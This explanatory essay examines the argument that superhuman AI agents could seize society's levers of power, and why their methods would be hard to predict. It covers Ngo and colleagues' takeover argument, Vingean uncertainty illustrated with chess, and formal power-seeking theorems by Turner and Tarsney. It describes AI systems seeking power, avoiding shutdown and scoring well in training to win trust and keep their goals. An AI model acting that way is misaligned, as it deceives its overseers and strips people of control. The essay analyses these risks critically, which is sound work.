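# Whether highly capable AI agents could gain control of the levers of power, and why their methods are hard to predict

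## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that takes actions to pursue a goal, rather than only answering questions. One example is a program that arranges a whole holiday, from comparing flights to paying for the hotel. Some researchers argue that agents more capable than people could gain control of the means by which people steer their societies, and that nobody can say in advance how they would do it. This argument is part of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue.

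Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, gave the argument a compact form, which they revised in March 2025. Their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that performs at or above human level on a wide range of intellectual tasks, such as writing software, formulating scientific theories or running a company. Most of the paper concerns how training could leave an AGI with goals that its developers never intended. In section 4.3 they turn to what such a system could do in the world, and their reasoning there has four steps:

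1. Highly intelligent agents are very effective at achieving their goals.
2. Many kinds of power are zero-sum, meaning that one party can have more only if another has less. People would use the power they hold to stop a system whose goals conflict with theirs, so the system has a reason to disempower them.
3. Nobody can predict the details of how an AGI with superhuman capabilities would pursue power.
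4. Deploying a power-seeking AGI is therefore an unacceptable risk, even if nobody can identify a specific path by which it would gain power.

In 2022, Ngo and colleagues reached a milder conclusion, writing that the effectiveness of highly intelligent agents was enough to make the prospect "very concerning". "Unacceptable risk" is a stronger kind of claim because it is about what people should do. Supporting it requires some view of how likely the bad outcome is and how much would be lost. On how much would be lost, they regard misaligned AGIs in control of the main levers of power as an existential threat to humanity. They also sketch two routes to such control as illustrations, one through AI assistants and one through new weapons.

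Step 3 answers sceptics who say that if nobody can describe the takeover, there is nothing to worry about. If the methods of a more capable agent are unpredictable, people would fail to describe the takeover whether or not one was possible, so their failure is little evidence either way. Step 3 is not a reason to expect the AI system to succeed, since a beginner's chess moves are also hard to predict and the beginner loses. The positive case has to come from steps 1 and 2.

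Step 1 can be read in two ways. If "intelligent" means "good at achieving goals", the step is true by definition, and the open question is whether an AI system that excels at software and science is intelligent in that sense. If it means "good at intellectual tasks", which is closer to how Ngo and colleagues define AGI, step 1 is a factual claim. It could be false for goals that depend on physical resources or on the consent of people who resist. Much of the disagreement about the whole argument is about this second reading.

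### Capability and goals

*Superhuman capability* is performance above that of the best people, either in one field or in most. Superhuman capability in one field is not necessarily worrying, since a pocket calculator has it in long division. Section 4.3 is about systems that have it across most intellectual work. A *superintelligence* is an AI system far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks, much as an adult is better than four-year-olds at every game and argument. As Ngo and colleagues use the idea, intellectual tasks exclude physical dexterity but include directing other people's physical work, as a manager does. This matters because people exercise much of their power by giving instructions.

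Ngo and colleagues give several reasons to think AI could far exceed human ability: biology limits the size and speed of brains, human working memory is small, and evolution adapted people to an ancestral environment rather than to programming or running a business. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet people vastly outthink chimpanzees. AI systems can also exchange information much faster than people can, and if they cost less than human workers, firms and governments could run more of them than there are workers now. I see no reason here to treat human ability as a ceiling, but these points don't establish how far above it a system could get or how much the extra ability would be worth.

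In this literature, a *goal* is defined by how a system works and doesn't imply feelings. Ngo and colleagues say a system has a goal if it has internal representations of outcomes its behaviour could influence, predicts which actions lead to which outcomes, and consistently uses these representations and predictions to choose actions it expects to lead to some favoured set of outcomes. When people in this debate say that an AI system "wants" something, they mean that it has a goal in this sense. A car's navigation program, for example, holds a map, works out where each turn leads, and keeps choosing turns that bring the car nearer the address, even after the driver misses one. Programmers built the map and the address into that program, whereas a neural network would have to learn its equivalents in training. In 2022 Ngo and colleagues called it an open question how far existing networks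 had done so.

A system is *misaligned* when its goals conflict with what developers and the public want of it. This doesn't require malice. For example, a call-centre worker whose bonus depends on the number of calls he finishes might start hanging up on customers with difficult problems, even though he knows his employer would object. Similarly, Ngo and colleagues argue that AGIs would understand that people prefer them not to seek power, but might not be motivated to respect that preference.

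### Power and its loss

*Power* is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, whatever one wants. Savings give people power because they can pay for a house or a lawsuit, even if the saver hasn't decided which. The *levers of power* are the means people use to steer societies: money, computing power, information, institutions, infrastructure and weapons. In a village sports club, the levers are the bank account and the membership list, and whoever manages both can more or less run the club.

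*Power-seeking* is acting to gain or keep power, usually because it helps with some other goal. A teenager who gets a driving licence before she has anywhere to drive is seeking power in a mild sense. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that some subgoals, such as survival and resources, help with almost any final goal. Ngo and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's standard example, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". The subgoals they list include acquiring tools and money, persuading or manipulating other agents, and preventing others from changing one's goals.

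Ngo and colleagues limit the thesis to *broadly-scoped* goals, which extend over long periods, large scales or unfamiliar situations. Popular versions often omit this condition. An agent whose only goal is to tidy one spreadsheet by five o'clock has little use for great wealth. Ngo and colleagues expect broader goals partly because companies and political leaders may see advantages in training AI systems to run organisations or outcompete rivals. Another reason is that a system may extend a goal beyond the situations where it learned that goal, as people do when they go from wanting their neighbours' approval to wanting fame.

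Two further terms describe what people stand to lose. *Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. *Disempowerment* is humanity's loss of the ability to decide its own future. An adult whose guardian makes every decision for her is in a similar position, even if she is well cared for. Loss of control can occur without disempowerment, since a company could lose control of one system on its own computers for an afternoon without affecting humanity's ability to decide its future.

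The guardian example bears on an objection some people have raised, that even very powerful AGIs would keep treating humanity well because cooperation benefits them more than conflict. Ngo and colleagues reply that at some point, keeping people in good conditions would probably take more resources than their willing cooperation was worth, as happened with horses once engines could do their work. They add that losing the ability to steer our own future would be very undesirable even if the AGIs stayed kind. The second reply is stronger because it doesn't depend on predicting how valuable human cooperation will be to AGIs. But someone who cares only about welfare, and not about self-government for its own sake, could reasonably find it unpersuasive.

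### Motive, ability and foresight

Arguments about AI takeover tend to conflate three questions: would a system seek power, could it get power, and could people foresee how? The owner of a small firm who worries about embezzlement faces a similar set of separate questions. He can ask whether the bookkeeper is inclined to steal, whether the firm's controls would let her, and whether he could describe her method beforehand, which he probably couldn't.

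Whether an AI system would have a motive to gain power, whether it could do so, and whether people could predict its methods are separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible. A system might have a strong incentive to gain power but lack the ability, or have the ability but no such goal. Its methods might also be predictable and still work, as an army's can when it is ten times the size of the defending force. Evidence about one question is therefore poor evidence about the others. Believers sometimes conclude that a system would take power because it would have a reason to, without showing that it could. Sceptics sometimes treat the lack of an explanation of how a system would take power as proof that it couldn't.

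In Ngo and colleagues' paper, instrumental convergence concerns the first question and step 1 concerns the second. Another claim, which they present as speculation, bears on both. A power-seeking system would have reasons to earn high scores during training, because high scores make its supervisors more likely to trust it and deploy copies of it, and make further training less likely to change its goals. If that is right, part of the answer to "could it get power?" is that people would give it some. Good behaviour under supervision would also be weaker evidence about motive than it looks.

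### Where the idea came from

The British statistician I. J. Good made most of the first half of the argument in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the result would be either a utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

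Good's better-known statement is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Chalmers's *The Singularity* treats this passage as the basic argument for an intelligence explosion. Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (reprinted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*). His article nevertheless opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

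The idea that a more intelligent agent's methods are hard to predict came from fiction. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* opens with a passage in which the novelist Vernor Vinge recalls trying to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that once there are intelligences greater than our own, extrapolation breaks down and the world passes beyond our understanding. Vingean uncertainty is named after him but is a less gloomy idea. It means being less sure of a more capable agent's next action while being more sure of the result, just as a passenger in a strange city can't name the taxi driver's next turn but expects to reach the airport.

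Concern about controlling AI was already in print by 2008, when the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* included a chapter by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He began his 2006 draft of the chapter by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. Ngo and colleagues associate the chapter with scenarios in which a few misaligned AGIs rapidly invent technologies far more powerful than any that humans control. They credit Stephen Omohundro with making the observation behind instrumental convergence in 2008, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed into an explicit thesis in 2012.

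Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014 and brought the argument to a much larger audience. Brundage (2015), reviewing it for the journal *Futures*, judged it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than earlier books on the subject. Ngo and colleagues later connected the argument to deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that now dominates the field. Earlier writers had mostly considered other kinds of AI. Ngo and colleagues explain how training might produce the goals that Bostrom could only suppose, though they acknowledge that many of their concepts remain abstract and informal.

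These claims concern systems more capable than those now in use. When Ngo, Chan and Mindermann first wrote, two surveys of machine-learning researchers had produced median estimates of 2061 and 2059 for the year AI will outperform humans at all tasks. In their revised notes, they point out that both surveys came before ChatGPT and the rapid progress around it. In late 2026, companies sell AI agents that write software and work on computer tasks for hours without step-by-step guidance. The strongest systems rival or beat specialists in some intellectual fields, but none outperforms the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

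## How can the outcome be predictable when the moves are not?

Ngo and colleagues claim that nobody can predict the details of how an AGI would pursue power. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes the more general claim that, in any domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones.

The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 in 1997, according to the history of computer chess in *Chess and Informatics*. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. IBM's programmers had built a program that played better than they did, so they couldn't have known its moves in advance.

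A reader commenting on the Arbital article objected that anyone could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its calculations on paper. This is true, though the reader conceded that it would take an unfeasible amount of time. The principle must therefore limit the predictor's time and tools, and Arbital's wording does include the phrase "without machine aid". A second copy of a chess program can often predict the first copy's moves, so anyone who calls a system unpredictable should say who is predicting it and with what help.

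### Two opponents with the same forecast

Vinge's Principle is about moves, and people can be confident about results without knowing the moves. Yudkowsky's 2008 blog post *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, so in any position he would guess the same move for either man, the one that looked best to him. For him, believing that Kasparov is the better player means giving a high probability to a win for Kasparov and less to a draw or a win for Mr. G. He could turn out to be wrong, so the belief has content even though it doesn't help him guess a single move.

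Arbital's article on Vingean uncertainty takes this further with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. (Yudkowsky had used a similar device, with Kasparov in place of Deep Blue, in *Expected Creative Surprises*, which he posted a day before *Belief in Intelligence*.) The thought experiment goes like this:

1. You play a game against Deep Blue. Before each of its moves, you write down a probability for every legal move it could make. If it has 20 legal moves and you know nothing about chess, you can give each of them 5%. If you know more, you might give 30% to a knight move and almost nothing to giving away the queen.
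2. You then play RandomBlue, which has no chess ability of its own. On each turn it takes the probabilities you would have written down for Deep Blue in that position and picks a move by lottery. If you gave the knight move 30%, RandomBlue plays it three times in ten.
3. Your forecast of the next move is therefore exactly the same for both opponents.
4. You nevertheless expect to lose to Deep Blue, and if you are a decent player you expect to beat RandomBlue.

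RandomBlue loses because your forecasts include your own mistakes. Suppose that on each turn you give blunders a combined 2% chance because you can't see what is wrong with them. Over 40 moves, RandomBlue's chance of avoiding them all is 0.98^40, or about 45%, so it blunders in more than half of its games. Deep Blue calculates what is wrong with those moves and avoids them.

One commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises* objected that a well-informed forecaster would give bad moves practically no probability, so RandomBlue, which draws its moves from those probabilities, would hardly ever play them. But a weaker player doesn't know which moves to rule out, which is much of why she is weaker. Another commenter pointed out that RandomBlue's strength depends on who supplies the forecasts. It would be very strong if Kasparov forecast his own moves, and it would play perfectly if the forecaster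 had completely solved chess. The gap in strength between Deep Blue and RandomBlue therefore measures how much the forecaster doesn't know about chess.

### Why this takes a limited reasoner

It is inconsistent to make the same forecast for every move and expect opposite results, and a reasoner with unlimited computing time couldn't do it. The moves in a game determine who won. If you have a probability for each move in each position, you can multiply the probabilities along any sequence of moves to get the probability of that whole game. You can then add up the probabilities of all the games you win to get your chance of winning. Since you gave Deep Blue and RandomBlue the same move probabilities, you would get the same chance against both.

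Nobody can do this sum for chess, because there are too many possible games. Arbital describes the difficulty as a lack of *logical omniscience*, the ability to know at once everything that follows from what you believe. A person without it predicts Deep Blue's next move by looking at the board, predicts the result from knowing that Deep Blue is good at chess, and never fully reconciles the two predictions. A logically omniscient person would notice that her move predictions had Deep Blue blundering far too often for a program with its record, and she would correct them.

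Vingean uncertainty arises when someone knows a general fact about an agent, such as how often it wins, but can't work out what that fact implies for each decision, so it doesn't depend on anything mysterious about superior intelligence.

### Good surprises and bad surprises

Because of the same difference, a move you thought unlikely should make you more pessimistic about your chances if Deep Blue plays it, but more optimistic if RandomBlue does.

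Deep Blue picks the move that it estimates has the highest chance of winning. According to Arbital, a move you didn't expect from it is therefore probably better than you thought, and better than the one you had thought best. You can't infer this from RandomBlue's choice, because RandomBlue picks at random from your own list.

Some invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose that in a certain kind of position, sacrificing the queen forces a win 2% of the time and loses the game otherwise, and you can't tell which case you are looking at. Suppose also that Deep Blue sacrifices the queen in 90% of the cases where it works and 0.1% of the cases where it doesn't. You should then expect the sacrifice with probability 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 1.9%. If Deep Blue makes it anyway, the probability that it works rises from 2% to 0.018/0.019, or about 95%. RandomBlue also sacrifices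 its queen 1.9% of the time, but equally often whether or not the sacrifice works, so when it does, the probability that the sacrifice works is still 2% and you can expect an easy game.

A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises* described an opponent who picks legal moves at random. You can't predict his moves, but you are confident that you'll win, and the stranger his moves look, the more confident you become. An agent's puzzling behaviour is a reason to worry only if you already know that the agent is capable.

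### How large the difference can be

Chess has a rating system that puts a number on the predictability of results. It is named after the physicist Arpad Elo, and it turns the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score:

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's, and E is the stronger player's average score per game, counting a win as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. When the ratings are equal, E is 0.5. A gap of 200 points gives 0.76 and a gap of 400 gives 0.91. With a gap of 800 points, 10^(−800/400) is 0.01, so E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The stronger player could average 0.99 by winning 98 games out of 100 and drawing the other two.

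Suppose the weaker player tries to guess the stronger player's moves and gets each one right 30% of the time. If the game lasts 40 moves and the guesses are independent, the chance of getting them all right is 0.3^40, or about 1 in 10^21. She can be almost certain who will win even though she has practically no chance of predicting every move. Even if she guessed each move with 90% accuracy, she would get the whole game right only about 1.5% of the time.

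Part of this contrast arises because "the stronger player wins" covers an enormous number of possible games, while the list of 40 moves picks out only one. In *SEQ RERUN Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a reader objected that coins have the same property even though they aren't intelligent. Nobody can predict each toss of a fair coin, but 100 tosses have a 96% chance of giving between 40 and 60 heads. The chance of guessing the whole sequence is about 1 in 10^30.

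As the objection shows, a process can have unpredictable steps and a predictable total without being a skilled agent. If you replace the coin with a lottery that uses your forecast for each toss, you get the same total, because the coin was already a lottery. If you replace Deep Blue with RandomBlue, which uses your forecast for each move in the same way, you get a much worse player. Commenters on *Belief in Intelligence* had a similar argument about pinball, where the ball always ends up in the hole at the bottom. One of them replied that you can predict where the ball will end up from the odds of each bounce alone, but you can't predict that Kasparov will win from your odds for each of his moves. To predict that, you have to know that he is trying to win.

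The Elo formula also shows that confidence about the result requires a large difference in skill. An amateur playing Deep Blue could have been sure of losing. Against Kasparov, Deep Blue scored 3.5 out of 6, or 0.58 per game, which corresponds to a gap of under 60 Elo points, though six games are too few to measure a gap that small. Before the match, its programmers had good reason to believe it would try to win, but little reason to be sure it would succeed.

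### What the forecast depends on

The example of the drive to the airport comes from *Belief in Intelligence*, where the driver is a friend of Yudkowsky's. To be confident of arriving, Yudkowsky has to assume that the friend wants him to catch the flight, and plans well enough and knows the city well enough to get him there. Predicting the winner of a contest also requires assuming that the more skilful side usually wins.

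If the friend secretly wanted his guest to stay another night, Yudkowsky would miss his flight, and the better the friend was at planning, the more certain that would be. Likewise, Kasparov's rating doesn't help predict the result if he is letting his niece win. When a forecaster is wrong about what an agent wants, the agent's skill makes the forecast less likely to come true, so people who don't know an agent's goal can't use this method to predict where it will end up. They may still be able to predict behaviour that would help with almost any goal, but that is a different kind of inference.

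The agent also needs to have shown skill at the task in question. A chess rating summarises a player's past results in chess, and the figure of 0.99 is only as good as that record. The rating doesn't predict how well the player drives. The figure also applies only when both players start with the same pieces, since a large enough handicap can cancel a rating advantage. No comparable record exists for AI systems gaining control of societies, so a prediction that they would succeed has to be inferred from their skill at other tasks and can't be more certain than that inference.

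Skill also has to make a difference to the result. In noughts and crosses it soon stops doing so. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. The argument behind Vinge's Principle loses its force in such a simple game, because people who can predict a perfect player's moves are only playing as well as they already could. Chess is different only because of its size. According to Plus' *Practice makes perfect*, it is a finite game in which both players can see everything, so perfect play is possible in theory, and two perfect players would know the whole game in advance.

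Yudkowsky cautions that every game takes place inside the real world. A tic-tac-toe program that could use its circuits as a radio transmitter, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent would have far more options than the nine squares allow. A novice who plays an ordinary chess program can't foresee its moves, but she knows it won't knock over the board. Her confidence comes from knowing what the program can affect, and would be misplaced if she were wrong about that.

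Skill has no effect in some games of chance. Even the most intelligent agent imaginable can expect to win only half its bets on a fair coin. Many activities mix skill and luck, and in these the better player's chance of coming out ahead depends heavily on the number of rounds. Someone with a 55% chance of winning each round has only a small advantage in a single round, but her chance of winning more than half is about 84% over 101 independent rounds and above 99.9% over 1,001. The result of a long series can therefore be predictable even if each round is close to a toss-up, but an agent that gets only one attempt does not benefit from this.

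An agent's result can be predictable even if the agent is no cleverer than the person predicting it. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* gave the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. He could predict the room's temperature but not when the heating would come on, since that depended on the weather and how many people were there. The thermostat works because it responds to whatever pushes the temperature away from 20°C. His general point was that the result is predictable because the actions were chosen to produce it. Kasparov's moves and the friend's turns were also chosen to produce a result, although Yudkowsky's reasons for not knowing them differed. He could learn the turns from a street map, but knowing the rules of chess wouldn't be enough to work out Kasparov's moves.

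### Can anyone prove that a smarter agent is unpredictable?

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, tried to turn Vinge's Principle into a formal result. He defined unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
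2. That person could then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition a superintelligence is smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

He repeated the proof a year later in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

The weakest step in the proof is the one from making the same decisions to being as smart. It fails if the person has a computer to do the predicting, or has a year to work out what the superintelligence decided in a second. Most people wouldn't call someone a brilliant mathematician just because he could reproduce a proof after studying it for ten years. The step is much more plausible if time and tools are limited, but then the proof only covers fast, unaided prediction. People who want to test a system before they use it also care about predictions made slowly or with tools.

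The proof also leaves open whether someone could predict most of an agent's decisions, even if nobody can predict all of them. Yampolskiy accepts that unpredictability doesn't rule out doing better than chance. He adds that such efforts face a general limit, which he thinks is particularly severe for superintelligent systems in unfamiliar domains, but the proof doesn't show how severe it is. As a rough guide, he suggests that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. He gives no data for this, and there are simple counterexamples. A perfect player of noughts and crosses surprises nobody, however intelligent it is in other ways, and a beginner's chess moves can surprise a grandmaster. Yudkowsky notes that an AI system could also be less competent than people overall and still be hard to predict, because it searches among options that people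 have trouble thinking about.

Yampolskiy connects his result to older theorems about computation, including Rice's theorem, which he summarises as the claim that no effective method can decide whether a program will show a particular non-trivial behaviour. The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but programmers can still prove things about particular programs, and regularly do. It also applies to all programs, intelligent or not, so it gives no special reason to think that smarter systems are harder to predict.

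A guarantee about what a system will do needn't include a list of its actions, so the proof doesn't support his conclusion that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". Someone who understands a chess program's code may be able to show that it will only make legal moves, without knowing which ones. Deep Blue's programmers were in a similar position when they decided to run it. According to *Vingean reflection*, they looked at how it searched through possible continuations and reached a justified belief that it was trying to win.

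Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, have tried to make this reasoning rigorous. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an AI system could reason reliably about improved versions of itself. The designing system can't list what its successor will do, so it has to approve the design based on statements such as "every action the successor takes will meet this condition". Such statements would be very useful for safety. Arbital describes this research as slowly getting started on the problem, so it is not yet a method for checking real systems.

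People can also predict large-scale behaviour without being able to predict the details. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some automata, the only way to find out exactly what the cells will do is to run them, yet Israeli and Goldenfeld could build simpler automata that reproduced the overall pattern. He also quotes Michael Nielsen, who thought people could at least use the laws of physics to rule out some futures.

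In chess, too, people can often predict some of the moves. When a player in check has only one legal move, a beginner can predict it with certainty, even if the player is Deep Blue. If one side takes a queen and the other can safely take a queen back, most players will guess the reply. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a program that predicts what people at different skill levels will play, and its developers extended the method to predict people's errors. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) compared Maia with a newer program, Allie, by the share of human moves each predicted correctly. Both programs were trained on human games to predict human moves, so they are not evidence that a weaker player can forecast a stronger one's difficult moves.

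Even a player who correctly guesses 38 of Deep Blue's 40 moves may lose because of the other two, and those two are unlikely to be a random sample. She can guess the recaptures and forced replies because she understands them. She will more often miss the moves whose purpose she doesn't see, and sometimes she might not see it even after the move. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who looks at a sketch of an air conditioner and can't tell that it would cool a house, because he would need facts that nobody then knew.

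## What can be predicted about an agent whose goals are unknown?

People who expected Deep Blue to beat an amateur knew that it was trying to win. People might not know a future AI agent's goal, but they can still make predictions based on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. Similarly, you don't know where a stranger at a railway station is going, but you can predict that she would rather not lose her wallet, since almost any trip is harder without it.

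Bostrom (2012), quoted in Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), calls a subgoal convergent if attaining it "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many different final goals and in many situations. A final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue convergent subgoals. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* lists the ones he had in mind: surviving, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, and acquiring better technology and more resources.

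Bostrom combined this with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that intelligence doesn't commit an agent to any particular final goal. A superintelligence might want only to make paperclips or, in one of Gallow's examples, to dance the Macarena. Bostrom therefore thought that people should be humble about predicting a superintelligence's ends but could still say something about its means.

Tarsney points out that many of the listed subgoals, such as resources and information, are forms of power because they let an agent do more. The claim then becomes that most agents will seek power, whatever else they want. Checking this requires defining "power" without mentioning a particular goal and deciding what "most agents" means.

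### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove a version of the claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the agent's world as a Markov decision process, a finite set of states with actions that move the agent between them, sometimes with an element of chance. A *reward function* gives each state a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes reward.

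They define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the largest discounted reward the agent could collect starting from state s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent receives it whatever it does. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

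Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random draw. If the agent can choose between two states to stay in, it will take the better one, and the better of two draws averages 2/3. With three such states, each one step away, the average is 3/4.

These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If the only reward were for being switched off, the switched-off state would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore define "most" by taking any reward function and considering every way of rearranging its numbers among the states. Their argument for the simplest case goes like this:

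1. An agent can go left or right and can't come back. Going right offers a copy of everything on the left, in different places, and something extra.
2. Take any reward function that makes left the better choice, and swap the rewards on the left with those of the matching places on the right.
3. Right is now the better choice.
4. Every arrangement that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, so at least as many arrangements favour right as left.

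The result for shutdown applies when the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. Suppose there are 1,000 states where the agent could stay forever, including being switched off, and one has a higher reward than all the others. Only 1 in 1,000 ways of rearranging the rewards among these states puts the highest reward on the switched-off state. In the rest, the optimal policy avoids shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If you keep the rules but replace the score with an arbitrary reward function, the best policy still usually avoids the ghosts, because a dead player can reach only the "game over" screen.

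The theorem isn't true by definition, because the state with more POWER isn't always the better choice for most goals. In another of the paper's examples, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3, yet with random rewards north is optimal only a third of the time. Going north is a detour for most goals, just as going through the capital is a detour for someone visiting the next village, even though the capital has better train connections.

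The theorem's assumptions are also far from the conditions of real AI systems. It covers optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, but Turner and colleagues note that trained systems are rarely optimal and most real tasks are only partly observable. They say they haven't proved that superintelligent agents would seek power, and that nobody yet understands formally when power-seeking policies would disempower others. They do conjecture that optimal policies for far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

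Measuring power by the best possible policy can give strange results, as an appendix to the paper points out. Some sequence of choices ends with you buying the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues suggest measuring power by the best policy the agent knows about instead. On this measure, an agent can gain power just by learning more, and two agents in the same position can disagree about which actions would increase their power. A forecaster who sees fewer options than the agent does could therefore be wrong about which of its moves would increase its power.

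### Power as a choice of lotteries

Tarsney wanted a result that assumed less about the agent's goals and surroundings. His agent moves through a finite decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events in which each path ends in one of at least three possible outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a *lottery*, a probability for each outcome. The agent's power in a given position is the set of lotteries it could choose from there. The agent assigns a utility to each outcome and picks the lottery with the highest expected utility.

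To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney imagines a "random agent", whose utilities come from a random process. The process doesn't favour any outcome in advance, doesn't rule out any set of utilities, and has no chance of producing an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes.

He compares positions in two main ways. Under *inclusion*, one position is more powerful than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. A random agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position than the less powerful one, but it isn't certain to, because its favourite lottery may be available in both. Under *interiority*, the more powerful position has to extend the agent's options in every direction. For example, suppose one position gives each of three outcomes a probability of one third, and another lets the agent keep those odds or move ten percentage points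 from any outcome to any other. Every agent that prefers some outcome to another will choose the second position, and will even accept a small enough risk to get there. Money and computing power could come close to this if they help with every goal.

Gallow objects that if "power" means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then power is useful by definition, but the same is true of free birthday candles. Tarsney replies that his results, though simple, cover several of the subgoals on Bostrom's list. An agent that survives can do nothing and get roughly the outcome it would have got by dying, so survival only adds to its options. Likewise, an agent that receives free information can ignore it.

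However, Tarsney concedes that most real choices involve trade-offs, so two real options will rarely if ever stand in either relation. For example, a job with a higher salary might leave less free time, so neither it nor the alternative includes everything the other offers. He also considers looser relations that, like Turner and colleagues' theorem, let outcomes swap places before the comparison. These rank more pairs of positions but give weaker predictions. If interiority holds after a swap, the agent is more likely, but not certain, to choose the more powerful position. If inclusion holds after a swap, the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other one.

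### Why no measure of power ranks every option

Tarsney asks whether some better measure could rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His Proposition 5 shows that it couldn't. The proof gives an agent a choice between two kinds of power, and the smallest version has three outcomes:

- With the *veto*, the agent removes any one outcome, and the other two get a probability of 1/2 each.
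- With the *boost*, the agent raises any one outcome to 3/5, and the other two get 1/5 each.

An agent that is easy to please regards two of the outcomes as perfect, with a utility of 1, and one as terrible, with a utility of 0. An agent that is hard to please regards one outcome as perfect and the other two as terrible. Their expected utilities are as follows:

| | Easy to please | Hard to please |
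|---|---|---|
| Veto | 1 | 1/2 |
| Boost | 4/5 | 3/5 |

The easy-to-please agent uses the veto to remove the only outcome it dislikes. The hard-to-please agent takes the boost, because vetoing one bad outcome would still leave it with an even chance of the other.

Agents will almost always choose the veto if nearly all of them are easy to please, and the boost if nearly all are hard to please. The three conditions for random agents allow both populations. A complete ranking has to put the veto above the boost, below it or level with it, so any complete ranking will be wrong about at least one of these populations.

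One measure that Tarsney considers takes every event the agent might want to bring about, finds the highest probability the agent could give it, and averages these probabilities. An agent can give a single outcome a probability of up to 1/2 with the veto and 3/5 with the boost. For an event that either of two outcomes would satisfy, the limits are 1 and 4/5. Averaged over all six events, the veto scores 0.75 and the boost 0.70. The measure therefore ranks the veto as more powerful, but someone who used it to forecast a population of hard-to-please agents would be wrong almost every time.

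People can forecast an agent's choice if they assume more about its goals. Suppose an agent gives its best outcome a utility of 1, its worst 0 and the remaining one m. The veto is worth (1 + m)/2 to it and the boost 3/5 + m/5, so it prefers the veto whenever m is above 1/3. If the three utilities were drawn independently and uniformly from some range before this rescaling, m would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and two thirds of agents would take the veto. But that forecast depends on an assumption about how agents get their goals, which can't be derived from the concept of power.

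### When success is likely enough to tempt most agents

Tarsney makes an exception for *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents want different kinds of partial power, but absolute power includes both kinds. No agent could expect to do better with anything else. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, and Tarsney expects most agents to be tempted by it unless their prospects without it are already very good or the drawbacks of seeking it are very large.

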